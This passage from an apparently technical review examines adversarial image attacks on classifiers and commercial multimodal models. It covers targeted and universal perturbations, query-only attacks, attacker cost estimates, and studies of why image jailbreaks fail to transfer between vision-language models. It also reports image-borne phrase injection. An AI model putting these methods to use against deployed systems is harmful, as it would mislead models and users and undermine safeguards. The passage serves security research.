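Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern on GPT-4o, with success rates of 26%, 82% and 95%. A small ε leaves less room for patterns that suggest the target across different encoders. An attacker with the victim model's weights could instead exploit that model's peculiarities, and Goodfellow and colleagues needed an ε of only 0.007, less than 2/255, to change GoogLeNet's label. Their attack was untargeted, so the comparison is rough, but it illustrates that transfer can require a larger change.

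VISTA's results at the two smaller bounds are unreliable. At these bounds, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give 24 success and keyword-matching rates for the version that queries the victim, on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 23 are identical to the rates that Li and colleagues had published for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, in the same positions in the table. Chance can't plausibly explain this, though a copying error might. The rates at 16/255 don't match in this way, but the overlap is a good reason to test VISTA-Proxy's 64% on Claude independently.

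### What this costs

The times in the table above cover only the optimisation. Including the questions to Qwen3-VL, VISTA-Proxy used about 15 hours of GPU time for 100 images, or nine minutes each. Stopping the optimisation once the loss is low enough reduces optimisation time from 6.35 to 3.28 minutes per image and lowers the success rate by one percentage point on each victim.

If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, M-Attack costs about four cents per image and VISTA-Proxy about 30 cents. The cheapest targeted query attack in the earlier price table cost $12 per image, against a classifier that returned every score. Per-input optimisation can therefore be practical for an attacker with one photograph, or a few hundred, who can optimise each of them on surrogates in minutes.

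Attacking many images still takes a long time. M-Attack takes 1.12 minutes per photograph, so 10,000 photographs take 187 hours on one GPU, and VISTA-Proxy needs about 1,500 hours. Several GPUs can share the work, but adding more doesn't make a one-minute calculation fast enough to alter each frame of a live video as it arrives. The attacker can't skip the calculation by reusing an old perturbation, because one that M-Attack computes for one photograph rarely works on another.

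### Image jailbreaks that didn't transfer

A surrogate model doesn't help if the target model responds differently to changes in the input. Jailbreaks, in which the altered image has to make the model answer harmful requests, are the clearest example.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether images optimised on one model also work on others, using more than 40 open models. They optimised each image to raise the probability of harmful answers to a set of harmful prompts, computing the gradient through the complete model. The image always worked on the attacked model, usually within 500 steps, and it also worked on prompts left out of the optimisation. But it had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

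Using more surrogates, which helps M-Attack so much, made no difference here. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on three different groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. This suggests that the eight models placed few real constraints on the image, so an image could work on all of them and still not work on others.

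They then tested transfer between four nearly identical models. All four started from the same weights, and three received extra training data. An image optimised on the first model raised the rate of harmful and useful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. An image that worked on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes.

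One small difference in training prevented transfer. These models have a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's features into a form the language model can use. Developers can train the connector alone first, then together with the language model (two stages), or train both together from the start (one stage). Images optimised on a one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both had started from the same weights.

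Schaeffer and colleagues eventually achieved strong transfer by attacking eight models that closely resembled the victim, but even this failed against the two-stage model. An attacker who wants to jailbreak a commercial model this way is unlikely to have eight models that resemble it so closely.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where the attacker makes the change. A data-space attack changes the input, such as the pixels given to a classifier or the words given to a language model. A representation-space attack changes the numbers inside the network while it processes the input. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer and representation-space attacks usually can't.

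Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second network uses Q⁻¹φ(x) as its representation and Qᵀw as its weights, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so the output is again w · φ(x). The networks behave identically but store their information in different coordinates.

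If the attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, the attack does the same harm to both networks, because they agree on every input. If the attacker instead adds a vector r to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · r and the second's by w · Qr. For an arbitrary Q, these two changes are almost never equal.

Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much of the effect remains when Q is a random rotation. The strongest r of a given length points in the direction of w. Its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This fraction is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)), or about 1.2% when H = 4,096. The probability that its size exceeds 10% for this H is below three in a billion.

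The proof assumes that the models agree on every input, which real models never do. It explains why a data-space attack might transfer but doesn't guarantee that it will. Gupta and colleagues accept that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and test the idea in three kinds of model.

They first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Pixel perturbations worked almost or about as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to create them. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the attacked model but rarely on others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much there.

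For language models, they compared ordinary text with soft prompts, which are embeddings that the attacker adjusts freely instead of choosing from the vocabulary. Soft prompts of 80 embeddings could jailbreak the attacked model, though results varied widely between runs, and had little effect on independently developed models. But the soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of a single Llama model at different stages of further training. The average cosine similarity between these versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. A representation-space attack can therefore transfer if the models use nearly the same coordinates.

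In the third test, Gupta and colleagues used multimodal models from the same family that Schaeffer and colleagues had studied. They optimised a text suffix on two models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Some of the 14 produced harmful answers every time and others never did. Adversarial images had not transferred between these models at all.

Gupta and colleagues explain this by treating the image as a representation-space attack on the language model. The language model receives only the numbers that the connector outputs, not the pixels, and no two of the models they compared had similar representations at that point. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised those numbers directly on the language model, the jailbreaks did transfer. This suggests that the connector is the main obstacle, which is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' result for one-stage and two-stage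 training.

However, calling the image a representation-space attack is an analogy that doesn't follow from the proof. Pixels are the input to the complete model, and an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between two complete models that agreed on every input. The evidence for the account comes from the connector experiments. It covers only models in which a connector joins a separate encoder to a language model, not those that process images and text together from the start.

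### Why do false descriptions transfer better?

M-Attack transfers to GPT-5, but the image jailbreaks didn't transfer even between open models that shared an encoder. Both methods change pixels, and if GPT-5 has a similar design to those open models, M-Attack's images also pass through a connector before they reach its language model.

The most likely reason is that M-Attack, unlike a jailbreak, relies on the victim model's normal behaviour. It only needs the victim's encoder to give the altered panda roughly the same features as a dog, and the rest of the model then responds as it was trained to respond to a picture of a dog. The attacker doesn't need to know how the connector works, and the gradient never passes through one. A jailbreak can't imitate the features of an ordinary photograph in this way, because ordinary photographs don't make a model answer requests that it would otherwise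 refuse. The optimisation has to find unusual features that push one particular connector and language model into harmful answers, and another connector will probably convert those features into something else.

M-Attack's objective also avoids the problem of different coordinates. Each encoder computes its own features for the target image, fᵢ(x_t), and the altered image has to match those, so the encoders don't need to produce the same numbers. The target is therefore an input that every model can process, including the victim, rather than a point in one model's representation. This is an interpretation of Gupta and colleagues' account, which they did not test on attacks of this kind.

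The difference may also lie partly in the optimisation, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that a different method might have changed their findings. They suggest that their images could vary in too many ways. An image of 512 × 512 pixels with 256 levels per colour has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions, whereas a text attack that chooses 20 tokens has around 10^100. M-Attack restricts this variation by limiting how much each pixel can change and by using random crops. Without the crops, it also fails on most images.

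The jailbreaks also had to meet a harder standard. One image had to work with many different prompts and produce answers that were both harmful and useful, while M-Attack optimises one image for one target and counts as successful at a similarity of 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues tried only to jailbreak their victims, and Li and colleagues tried only to make theirs misdescribe a picture. The studies therefore differ in goal, method and scoring, and neither shows how much each difference matters.

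## Can one perturbation serve many inputs?

With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one small perturbation δ can change an image classifier's label for most ordinary photographs.

They looked for a δ that meets two conditions:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and

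P[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − ξ.

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for image x, P is the probability over images drawn from some distribution, such as ordinary photographs, and ξ is the share of failures the attacker will accept. With ξ = 0.2, δ must change the label on at least 80% of images. A targeted version requires f(x + δ) = t for one chosen label t. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that there is no natural threshold at which a perturbation becomes universal. Studies therefore report the share of images on which the perturbation worked.

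### Building the perturbation one image at a time

The original algorithm works through a set of sample images:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Add the current δ to the next image. If the label changes, leave δ as it is and go on to the following image.
3. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change that pushes this already perturbed image across the decision boundary, and add it to δ.
4. Project δ back within the bound, by cutting any value larger than ε down to ε.
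5. At the end of the set, measure the share of labels that δ changes. Stop if it has reached 1 − ξ, and otherwise go through the images again.

The search in step 3 starts from x + δ rather than x, so each image adds only the extra change needed to fool the model on that image. Adding up perturbations computed separately for each input worked much less well at the same overall size. The projection in step 4 can undo earlier progress, which is one reason the algorithm needs several passes.

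Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, about ten per class, to compute one perturbation for each of six classifiers, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 10 out of 255. The perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other photographs, depending on the classifier. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels. Most of the perturbed images received one of a few labels, which the algorithm had not targeted. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

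### Following the average gradient

Step 3 is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each image. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a single objective:

maximise (1/N) · Σᵢ min{L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), β}, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j.

The attacker solves this by projected gradient descent, with each step following the average gradient over a batch of images.

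The loss has no upper limit, so without the cap β, δ could raise the average loss by making the classifier extremely wrong about a few images without affecting the others. The cap stops an image from contributing to the gradient once its loss reaches β, so the remaining steps go towards images that are still classified correctly.

Shafahi and colleagues ran both algorithms for ten passes over the same 5,000 photographs. On the classifier Inception v1, the perturbation from their algorithm reduced accuracy on new photographs from 69.7% to 19.8% and took 482 seconds to compute. The original algorithm's perturbation reduced it only to 40.7% and took 9,856 seconds. On VGG-16, their algorithm was about six times as fast and again reduced accuracy more.

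### Why one direction works on many images

The linear model from the first section uses the same weights for every image, so the same sign pattern works best for every image. In a two-class linear classifier, that pattern is a universal direction. However, adding δ pushes every image towards the same class, so it changes the label only for images of the other class.

In a deep network, the boundary near each photograph has its own normal, but these normals lie largely in a shared subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the normals for many photographs and extracted the 100 directions that accounted for most of them. A random combination of these directions changed the label on nearly 38% of other photographs, compared with 10% for a completely random perturbation of the same length. Their algorithm changed 85% of labels at that length, because it picks a good direction within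 the subspace instead of a random one.

In a later paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the boundaries are flat and their normals lie in m dimensions, a universal perturbation needs a length of at most about √m times the distance to the boundary. For deep networks, m is too large for this bound to account for perturbations as small as the ones they had found, so they added the curvature of the boundaries to the explanation based on shared normals.

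A simple case shows why curvature helps. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the boundary and the attacker moves it sideways, at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the image never crosses it. If the boundary bends round the image like a circle of radius R, the image crosses after a distance of √(2R − 1), or about 14 when R = 100. By comparison, a 224 × 224 colour image moved in a random direction would have to travel roughly √150,528, or 388, to cross a flat boundary. The attacker therefore needs only a direction along which the boundaries around most images bend inwards, rather than the shortest path for each image.

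The 2017 paper found such shared directions in deep networks, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that universal perturbations lie mostly within them. The same review cautions that a curved boundary isn't necessarily easier to cross than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on the distance to the boundary. Researchers have observed that the curved directions are also the vulnerable ones in neural networks, but this isn't a general law.

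Another explanation is that, to the classifier, a universal perturbation is in effect a picture of the target class and the photograph is background noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared a classifier's scores for all 1,000 classes on a photograph alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation and were almost unrelated to those for the photograph. With a per-input perturbation, the reverse was true. When magnified, the sea lion perturbation even contains shapes that a person can recognise as sea lions.

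If this is right, the attacker doesn't need the victim's training data, because almost any photographs will do as background. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ImageNet and three unrelated collections of photographs. On GoogLeNet, the average targeted success rate was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to resemble real pictures.

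### What a shared perturbation gives up

A universal perturbation usually has to be larger than one made for a single input. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier work on ImageNet used changes of up to 10 out of 255, whereas 2 is often enough for an untargeted attack on a single image.

Park and colleagues measured the loss another way. They gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label and trained a new classifier on the results. Only the perturbations connected the images with their labels, so the classifier's accuracy on normal photographs shows how much real information about the classes the perturbations contained. Accuracy was 74.5% with per-input perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

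Accuracy fell as soon as images had to share a perturbation. It was 57.1% with two images per perturbation, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Sharing only among images of the same class barely helped. A per-input perturbation apparently uses many weak correlations specific to that image, and most of them disappear when the same δ also has to work on other images.

When Park and colleagues shifted perturbations by more than eight pixels, per-input ones stopped working but universal ones kept part of their effect. Universal perturbations could therefore still be useful against a service that crops or pads images before they reach the model.

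Universal perturbations transfer to other models much better when the attacker wants any wrong label than when the attacker wants a specific one. In the original experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation on VGG-19 that changed between 54% and 74% of labels on five other classifiers. They called such perturbations "doubly universal". But in Zhang and colleagues' test, a perturbation that made ResNet-152 label 70% of images as sea lions did so for less than 2% of images on any of four other classifiers. Only the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19 showed much targeted transfer. Park and colleagues also found that targeted universal perturbations transfer less well than per-input ones.

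These perturbations came from a single surrogate, with nothing to discourage overfitting. In *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions*, Wujunde (2019) optimised abstract patterns until VGG-19 labelled them "starfish", then sent them to Clarifai's commercial service. None of the plain patterns worked. Rotating, scaling and shifting the pattern during optimisation raised the success rate to 51%, and drawing it with a small network that produces only smooth shapes raised the rate to 86%. These were whole images, not faint changes to photographs, so the rates are weak evidence about attacks that must keep their changes within a bound. They suggest that a targeted pattern can transfer if the optimisation can't rely on fine noise, much as random crops helped M-Attack.

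### Learning the perturbation through queries alone

An attacker can also build a universal perturbation without a surrogate. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) did this in *You Only Query Once*, limiting themselves to one or two queries per image to make the attack harder to detect. Ordinary query attacks send hundreds of near-copies of one picture, which a provider can look for. An attacker who sends 40,000 different photographs produces no such cluster.

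The method works because the attacker wants to raise the loss averaged over all images, and any image gives a noisy measurement of that average. The attacker therefore doesn't need to return to the same image. To reduce the number of unknowns, Willmott and colleagues optimised a small tile and repeated it across the picture. An 8 × 8 pixel tile has only 192 colour values.

With two queries per image, the gradient estimate resembles the one from evolution strategies, with an extra average over images:

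ĝ = (1/BJ) · Σⱼ Σ_b [L(x_jb + δ + μzⱼ) − L(x_jb + δ − μzⱼ)] / 2μ · zⱼ.

The attacker queries the model on B new images (ten in these experiments), once with each of J test patterns zⱼ, scaled by μ, added and once with it subtracted. Both queries use the same photograph, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference between the two results. The attacker then averages this estimate with earlier ones and moves δ one step.

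With one query per image, nothing cancels. Willmott and colleagues used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which directions are worth exploring:

1. Draw 150 tiles at random from a normal distribution.
2. Add each tile to a different new photograph, query the model once and record the loss.
3. Rank the tiles by loss. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and stretch it along the directions in which they differ from the rest.
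4. Draw 150 new tiles and repeat.

A tile can rank highly just because its photograph was easy to misclassify. A large population averages out this luck, and using ranks instead of raw losses keeps one extreme result from dominating the update.

For untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05, the one-query and two-query versions both used 40,000 photographs. With one query per photograph, the resulting perturbation fooled ResNet-50 on 67% of new photographs, and with two queries it did so on 71%. The rates for Inception v3 were 22% and 46%.

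Targeted attacks needed far more queries. With two queries per image and four million in total, the perturbations made ResNet-50 assign 44% to 52% of photographs to the chosen class, depending on the class. With one query per image and 40 million in total, the success rate was 21%. The paper's abstract gives 66% for the version with two queries, but the detailed results for ResNet-50 don't support this. The paper reports an average of 66.8% for handwritten digits, so the abstract's figure may come from that experiment. At one query per image, 40 million queries would also require 40 million images, but the paper describes a pool of about 14 million, so either the attack reused images or the query count is wrong.

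Both estimators need score access. The targeted attack with two queries per image used a μ of 0.0001, the same as ZOO's step h and too small to register in an 8-bit image. The CMA-ES tiles start with typical changes of about eight 8-bit levels, so they should survive rounding much better. Willmott and colleagues tested neither version on a commercial service.

### When does the upfront cost pay off?

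Suppose a universal perturbation costs T once and a per-input attack costs t for each input. If both always succeed, the universal one is cheaper after T/t inputs. Usually it succeeds less often, so the fair comparison is the cost per success. With success rates s_u for the universal attack and s_p for the per-input one, the costs are equal when the number of inputs is

N = (T / t) · (s_p / s_u).

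Square Attack is a suitable comparison for the untargeted case because it also uses scores. It averaged 73 queries per image on ResNet-50 at the same ε, and every attack succeeded. The universal attack with one query per image used 40,000 queries, enough for Square Attack to fool about 548 images. The universal perturbation succeeds on 67% of images, so it would have to be applied to about 810 photographs to fool as many.

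The table applies the formula to other cases. The first row assumes the attacker has the model's weights. It compares the 50,000 gradient calculations that Shafahi and colleagues' method used on Inception v1 with the number needed for a forty-step attack on each image. The targeted rows use the version of Ilyas and colleagues' attack that uses all scores, which succeeded on 99% of images.

| Universal attack | One-time cost | Success rate | Per-input cost | Break-even |
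|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, with weights | 50,000 gradients | about 72% | 40 gradients | 1,750 images |
| Untargeted, one query per image | 40,000 queries | 67% | 73 queries | 810 images |
| Untargeted, two queries per image | 80,000 queries | 71% | 73 queries | 1,530 images |
| Targeted, two queries per image | 4 million queries | 44% to 52% | 11,550 queries | 660 to 770 images |
| Targeted, one query per image | 40 million queries | 21% | 11,550 queries | 16,700 images |

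The targeted rows are rougher estimates than the others, because Ilyas and colleagues attacked a different classifier with larger images. The figure of 11,550 queries is also a median, so the true break-even points may be lower.

An attacker who needs every photograph to succeed can try the universal perturbation first, then run Square Attack on the third that fail. This breaks even at almost the same number of photographs, about 830, counting the one query needed to try the perturbation on each. The number may be higher in practice, because photographs that resist a universal perturbation are probably harder than average for Square Attack too.

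At $1 per 1,000 queries and 1,800 requests a minute, the untargeted perturbation costs $40 and takes 22 minutes. The targeted one with two queries per image costs $4,000 and takes 37 hours. Willmott and colleagues call their targeted query counts outside "the realm of practicality", which is true for an attacker with only a few pictures. An attacker with 10,000 pictures and the same target for all of them would pay 40 cents per picture, against about $12 for the per-input attack, but the perturbation would fail on about half of them.

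When attacking each input separately takes few queries, a universal perturbation must be reused on more inputs before it saves any. Liu and colleagues needed about 20 queries per photograph on commercial labelling services. None of these studies tested a universal perturbation on those services, but if one worked as well there as on ResNet-50, it would save queries only after about 3,000 photographs. The attacker would also have to use it that many times before the provider next updated the model.

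### Generators

A network that produces perturbations is a middle option between these two approaches. The attacker trains the network once, and each perturbation then takes a single forward pass and no gradient calculation. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) used this approach both for universal perturbations and for ones that vary with the photograph.

*AnyAttack* (2024) applies the idea to models that combine images and text. A fixed surrogate encoder converts a target image into features, and a decoder turns these features into noise. During training, the attacker adds the noise to an unrelated picture and adjusts the decoder so that the result resembles the target to the encoder. *VisInject* (2026) took the published weights and used them without retraining:

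x_a = clip(x_c + clip(δ(x_u))),

where x_u is the target image, x_c is the clean photograph and the inner clip limits the noise to 16/255. The noise depends only on the target, so the attacker can add it to any photograph. For a given target it is a universal perturbation, and a new target takes only one more pass through the network. *VisInject* points out that the method can aim at a target image but has no built-in way to make a model write a particular phrase.

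Even generators that take the photograph as input may ignore most of it. *NAT* (2025) reports that they often produce the same pattern whatever the image, so in practice they are universal attacks and transfer only if that pattern affects the victim. *NAT* instead trains several generators, each to disrupt a single neuron of the surrogate, and tries their outputs on the victim. This improved transfer considerably with fewer than ten queries, far fewer than most searches from scratch use.

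A generator isn't always worth training. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) compares a generator with optimising δ directly by gradient. The generator's universal perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 84% of images, while direct optimisation fooled it on 94% to 97%. A generator makes more sense for an attacker who needs many different perturbations, for example one for each of a thousand targets.

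### Printed patches

A patch replaces the pixels in a small area with a conspicuous pattern instead of changing the whole picture slightly. The bound ε doesn't apply, so *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines such attacks separately from small additive perturbations.

A printed patch has to be universal because it can't change between camera frames. It also has to work from different distances and angles. Often it has to transfer between models as well, because someone who attaches a patch to a road sign may not know which model a passing car uses, as *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. The attacker doesn't need to send the image, though, because anyone who photographs the scene and uploads the picture to a commercial model submits the patch with it.

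## Do universal perturbations work against current commercial multimodal models?

A single perturbation can make a commercial multimodal model misdescribe many different photographs, though less reliably than a perturbation made for each one. The most direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who optimised perturbations on open image encoders and added them to photographs not used in the optimisation. The attack succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o, 56.7% against Gemini-2.0 and 15.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced all three, and the test counted fairly weak resemblances as successes.

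### One perturbation for each target image

The attacker picks a target image x_t, say a photograph of a cat, and looks for a single δ that makes any photograph look like the cat to the victim model. Lu and colleagues use a small set of photographs x₁ to xₙ to stand for "any photograph" and several open encoders to stand for the unknown victim:

minimise Σₖ Σᵢ D(fᵢ(xₖ + δ), fᵢ(x_t)), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j.

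Here fᵢ gives the features from encoder i, and D measures how much two sets of features differ. With only one photograph in the sum, the objective is the same kind that the per-input attacks M-Attack and FOA-Attack use.

Lu and colleagues took 100 target images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each target, they learned a perturbation with ε = 16/255 from 20 photographs (the seen images) and tested it on 30 others (the unseen images). As in the tests of per-input attacks, a language model rated the similarity between the victim model's captions of the target and the altered photograph, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success.

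The table gives success rates for the two per-input attacks, a plain universal attack, and Lu and colleagues' method. The plain universal attack is FOA-Attack with its objective changed so that all 20 photographs share one perturbation.

| Attack | GPT-4o: seen | GPT-4o: unseen | Gemini-2.0: seen | Gemini-2.0: unseen | Claude: seen | Claude: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 91.2% | 3.4% | 80.3% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
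| FOA-Attack | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.4% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 2.6% |
| Plain universal attack | 66.7% | 38.0% | 61.3% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

The per-input perturbations almost never work on a new photograph, because they can depend on details of the original. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, FOA-Attack had used shadows in the original photograph to suggest a cat, and the same perturbation no longer suggested one on a photograph without those shadows. Part of the remaining 3% success rate may be coincidence, because a few photographs will resemble the target anyway.

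Optimising one shared perturbation over 20 photographs, without any further technique, raises the attack's success rate on new photographs from about 3% to 38% on GPT-4o. This gain of about 35 percentage points is larger than the 23.7 points added by Lu and colleagues' improvements.

On Claude, the shared perturbation also did better on the seen images than the perturbations M-Attack and FOA-Attack made for each image separately. Sharing one perturbation across images may prevent overfitting to the surrogates as well as to the photograph, much as random crops do for M-Attack. But Claude resists some per-input attacks less than others, and VISTA-Proxy reached 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

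### Noise in the gradient

Each step of a universal attack with random crops uses a random photograph from the set, a random crop of that photograph and a random crop of the target image. Lu and colleagues call this "triple randomization". One step might compare a patch of sky with the cat's ear, and the next a car door with the sofa behind the cat. The gradients from these steps can point in very different directions, so δ moves back and forth instead of steadily approaching a solution.

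Their main remedy is to compare the altered photograph with several crops of the target. If ĝₘ is the average gradient over m independent random crops, then

Var(ĝₘ) = (1/m) · Var(∇ℓ(δ; v)),

where ℓ(δ; v) is the loss for one random crop v. With four crops the variance falls to a quarter, and the typical error in the gradient halves. The average still points, on average, in the same direction as before.

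The formula covers only the noise from cropping the target. The choice of photograph and the crop of that photograph also add noise, so with m target crops the total variance has the form A + B/m, where B comes from the target crops and A from everything else. Once B/m is small compared with A, more target crops hardly help. This fits the measured success rates against GPT-4o on unseen images, which were 42.0% with two crops, 61.7% with four, 64.7% with eight and 61.7% with 16.

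Three of the four crops are random, and the fourth is fixed around the point in the target image where a surrogate's attention is highest, which is often on the main object. The formula doesn't apply to the fixed crop, and including it every time biases the gradient towards that part of the target. Lu and colleagues accept the bias because the crop gives a steadier signal. In a test without the learned starting point described below, using several random crops raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 38.0% to 46.7%, and adding the fixed crop raised it to 51.0%.

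### Ignoring the parts that don't match

FOA-Attack also matches patches of the photograph to patches of the target, but a shared perturbation can't turn every patch of every photograph into part of a cat. Optimising it to do so produces accidental matches, such as a patch of gravel that slightly resembles fur.

Lu and colleagues therefore give more weight to the patches that already match. They summarise the target's patches as a few typical vectors and find r, the highest cosine similarity between a patch of the altered photograph and any of these vectors. The patch's weight is

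w = σ((r − γ) / β),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The constant γ sets the similarity at which the weight reaches one half, and β sets how sharply it rises around that point. The attack then matches the patches by optimal transport, as FOA-Attack does, but uses these weights.

This weighting helps less than the target crops. By itself, it raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 38.0% to 46.3%, but it added only one percentage point when the attack already used the random and fixed crops. On Claude, adding it to the crops lowered the rate from 11.7% to 10.0%. The weighting and the crops apparently solve much the same problem.

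### A learned starting point

An attacker who wants perturbations for many targets can also reuse what the earlier optimisations had in common. Lu and colleagues learn a starting perturbation δ₀ with Reptile, a simple method for finding a starting point that adapts quickly to new tasks:

1. Pick 16 target images and optimise a perturbation for each, starting from δ₀, for five rounds.
2. Average the 16 results to get δ̄.
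3. Move the starting point towards the average, δ₀ ← clip(δ₀ + η(δ̄ − δ₀)), where η sets how far it moves.
4. Repeat with another 16 targets, 125 times in all.

The attacker then optimises each target's perturbation from the learned δ₀ instead of zero. With 300 rounds of optimisation, starting from δ₀ raised the success rate on unseen images from 52.0% to 61.7% on GPT-4o and from 49.0% to 56.7% on Gemini. The difference is larger for short runs. After 50 rounds, the success rate on GPT-4o was 54.7% when starting from δ₀ and 25.0% when starting from zero.

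However, the pseudocode draws the practice targets from the same pool as the final test targets. With 125 repetitions of 16 targets and a pool of 100, each target would be used for practice about 20 times. Part of the gain may therefore come from earlier practice on the same targets. Training δ₀ on one set of targets and testing it on another would show how much it helps with new ones.

### Twenty photographs may not be enough

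The number of photographs used to learn the perturbation makes a large difference:

| Learning images per target | GPT-4o: seen | GPT-4o: unseen | Gemini-2.0: unseen | Claude: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% | 40.0% | 12.8% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.0% |

An attack optimised on two photographs can exploit details that happen to occur in both, whereas one optimised on 20 has to rely more on patterns that work against any background. It therefore does slightly worse on the seen images and much better on new ones. This method could probably exceed 61.7% on GPT-4o with more photographs, because the rate on unseen images was still rising steeply at 20. Photographs cost an attacker almost nothing, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 for their classifier attacks, but using more would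 take more computation.

The percentages in this table suggest that it covers fewer than 100 targets. On the seen images, the rates are multiples of 5% with two learning images, 2% with five, 1% with ten and 0.5% with 20. Ten targets would produce this pattern. With two learning images per target, for example, there would be 20 images in total, so each would account for 5%. The rates in the tests of the crops, the patch weights and the starting point also fit ten targets.

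The main comparison contains the same 61.7% and 56.7%, so these figures may also rest on ten targets and 300 unseen images. The 95% confidence interval for 61.7% would then extend 5.5 percentage points either way if the images were independent, but it would be wider because 30 images share each perturbation and some targets are easier than others. The improvement over the plain universal attack is too large to dismiss, but its size is not known to a tenth of a percentage point. Claude's result is 15.9% in the main comparison and 15.0% here, so it may come from a different run.

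### How much of the target gets through?

A caption can reach a similarity of 0.3 without describing the target well. Lu and colleagues also checked the captions for three keywords per target. On unseen images, 52.0% of GPT-4o's captions matched at least one keyword, 34.5% at least two and 9.9% all three. Gemini's rates were almost identical, while Claude's were 14.5%, 8.7% and 2.2%.

The average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27, below the threshold for success. Even if every failed image scored zero, the successful ones would average only about 0.44. For M-Attack on the images it was optimised for, the same calculation gives at most 0.58. The universal perturbation therefore succeeds less often, and its successes tend to be weaker.

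The average score also limits how many images could meet a stricter threshold. If 61.7% of images score above 0.3, they contribute at least 0.185 to the average of 0.27. That leaves about 0.085, or 0.09 allowing for rounding, for the amounts by which scores exceed 0.3. At most 45% of images could then reach 0.5, and at most 18% could reach 0.8. The real rates are probably lower, because these limits assume that every other image scores as low as possible.

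Whether this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker may need only one keyword to make a street photograph count as containing a cat, but needs nearly all the keywords to make the model report a particular scene.

*VisInject* found an even wider gap when the target was a phrase, such as a web address, instead of an image. It tested perturbations on four open models and compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean photograph and one to the altered version. A simple text comparison showed that 66.4% of the answers had changed, and a language model classified 46.6% as substantially or completely changed. But only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the target phrase, and two contained the phrase itself or something very close to it.

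An attack can therefore have a success rate of 66% or less than 1%, depending on whether any change in the answer counts as success. Most of the few successes were on screenshots and documents, which normally contain text for a model to copy. The 66.4% figure also combines very different results across models. The answers of BLIP-2, an older multimodal model, didn't change in any of its 2,205 pairs, while the other models' answers changed at least 99% of the time. *VisInject* suggests several possible causes, including the way BLIP-2 shrinks the image and compresses its features, but doesn't determine which is responsible.

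These results are weak evidence of how well Lu and colleagues' attack would deliver a phrase. *VisInject* first computed an image that makes open models write the phrase, then passed it through AnyAttack's ready-made noise generator, which may have lost much of the phrase. Lu and colleagues optimise the perturbation directly for a target image, and an image encoder is trained to represent a target such as a picture of a cat.

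### Targets described in words

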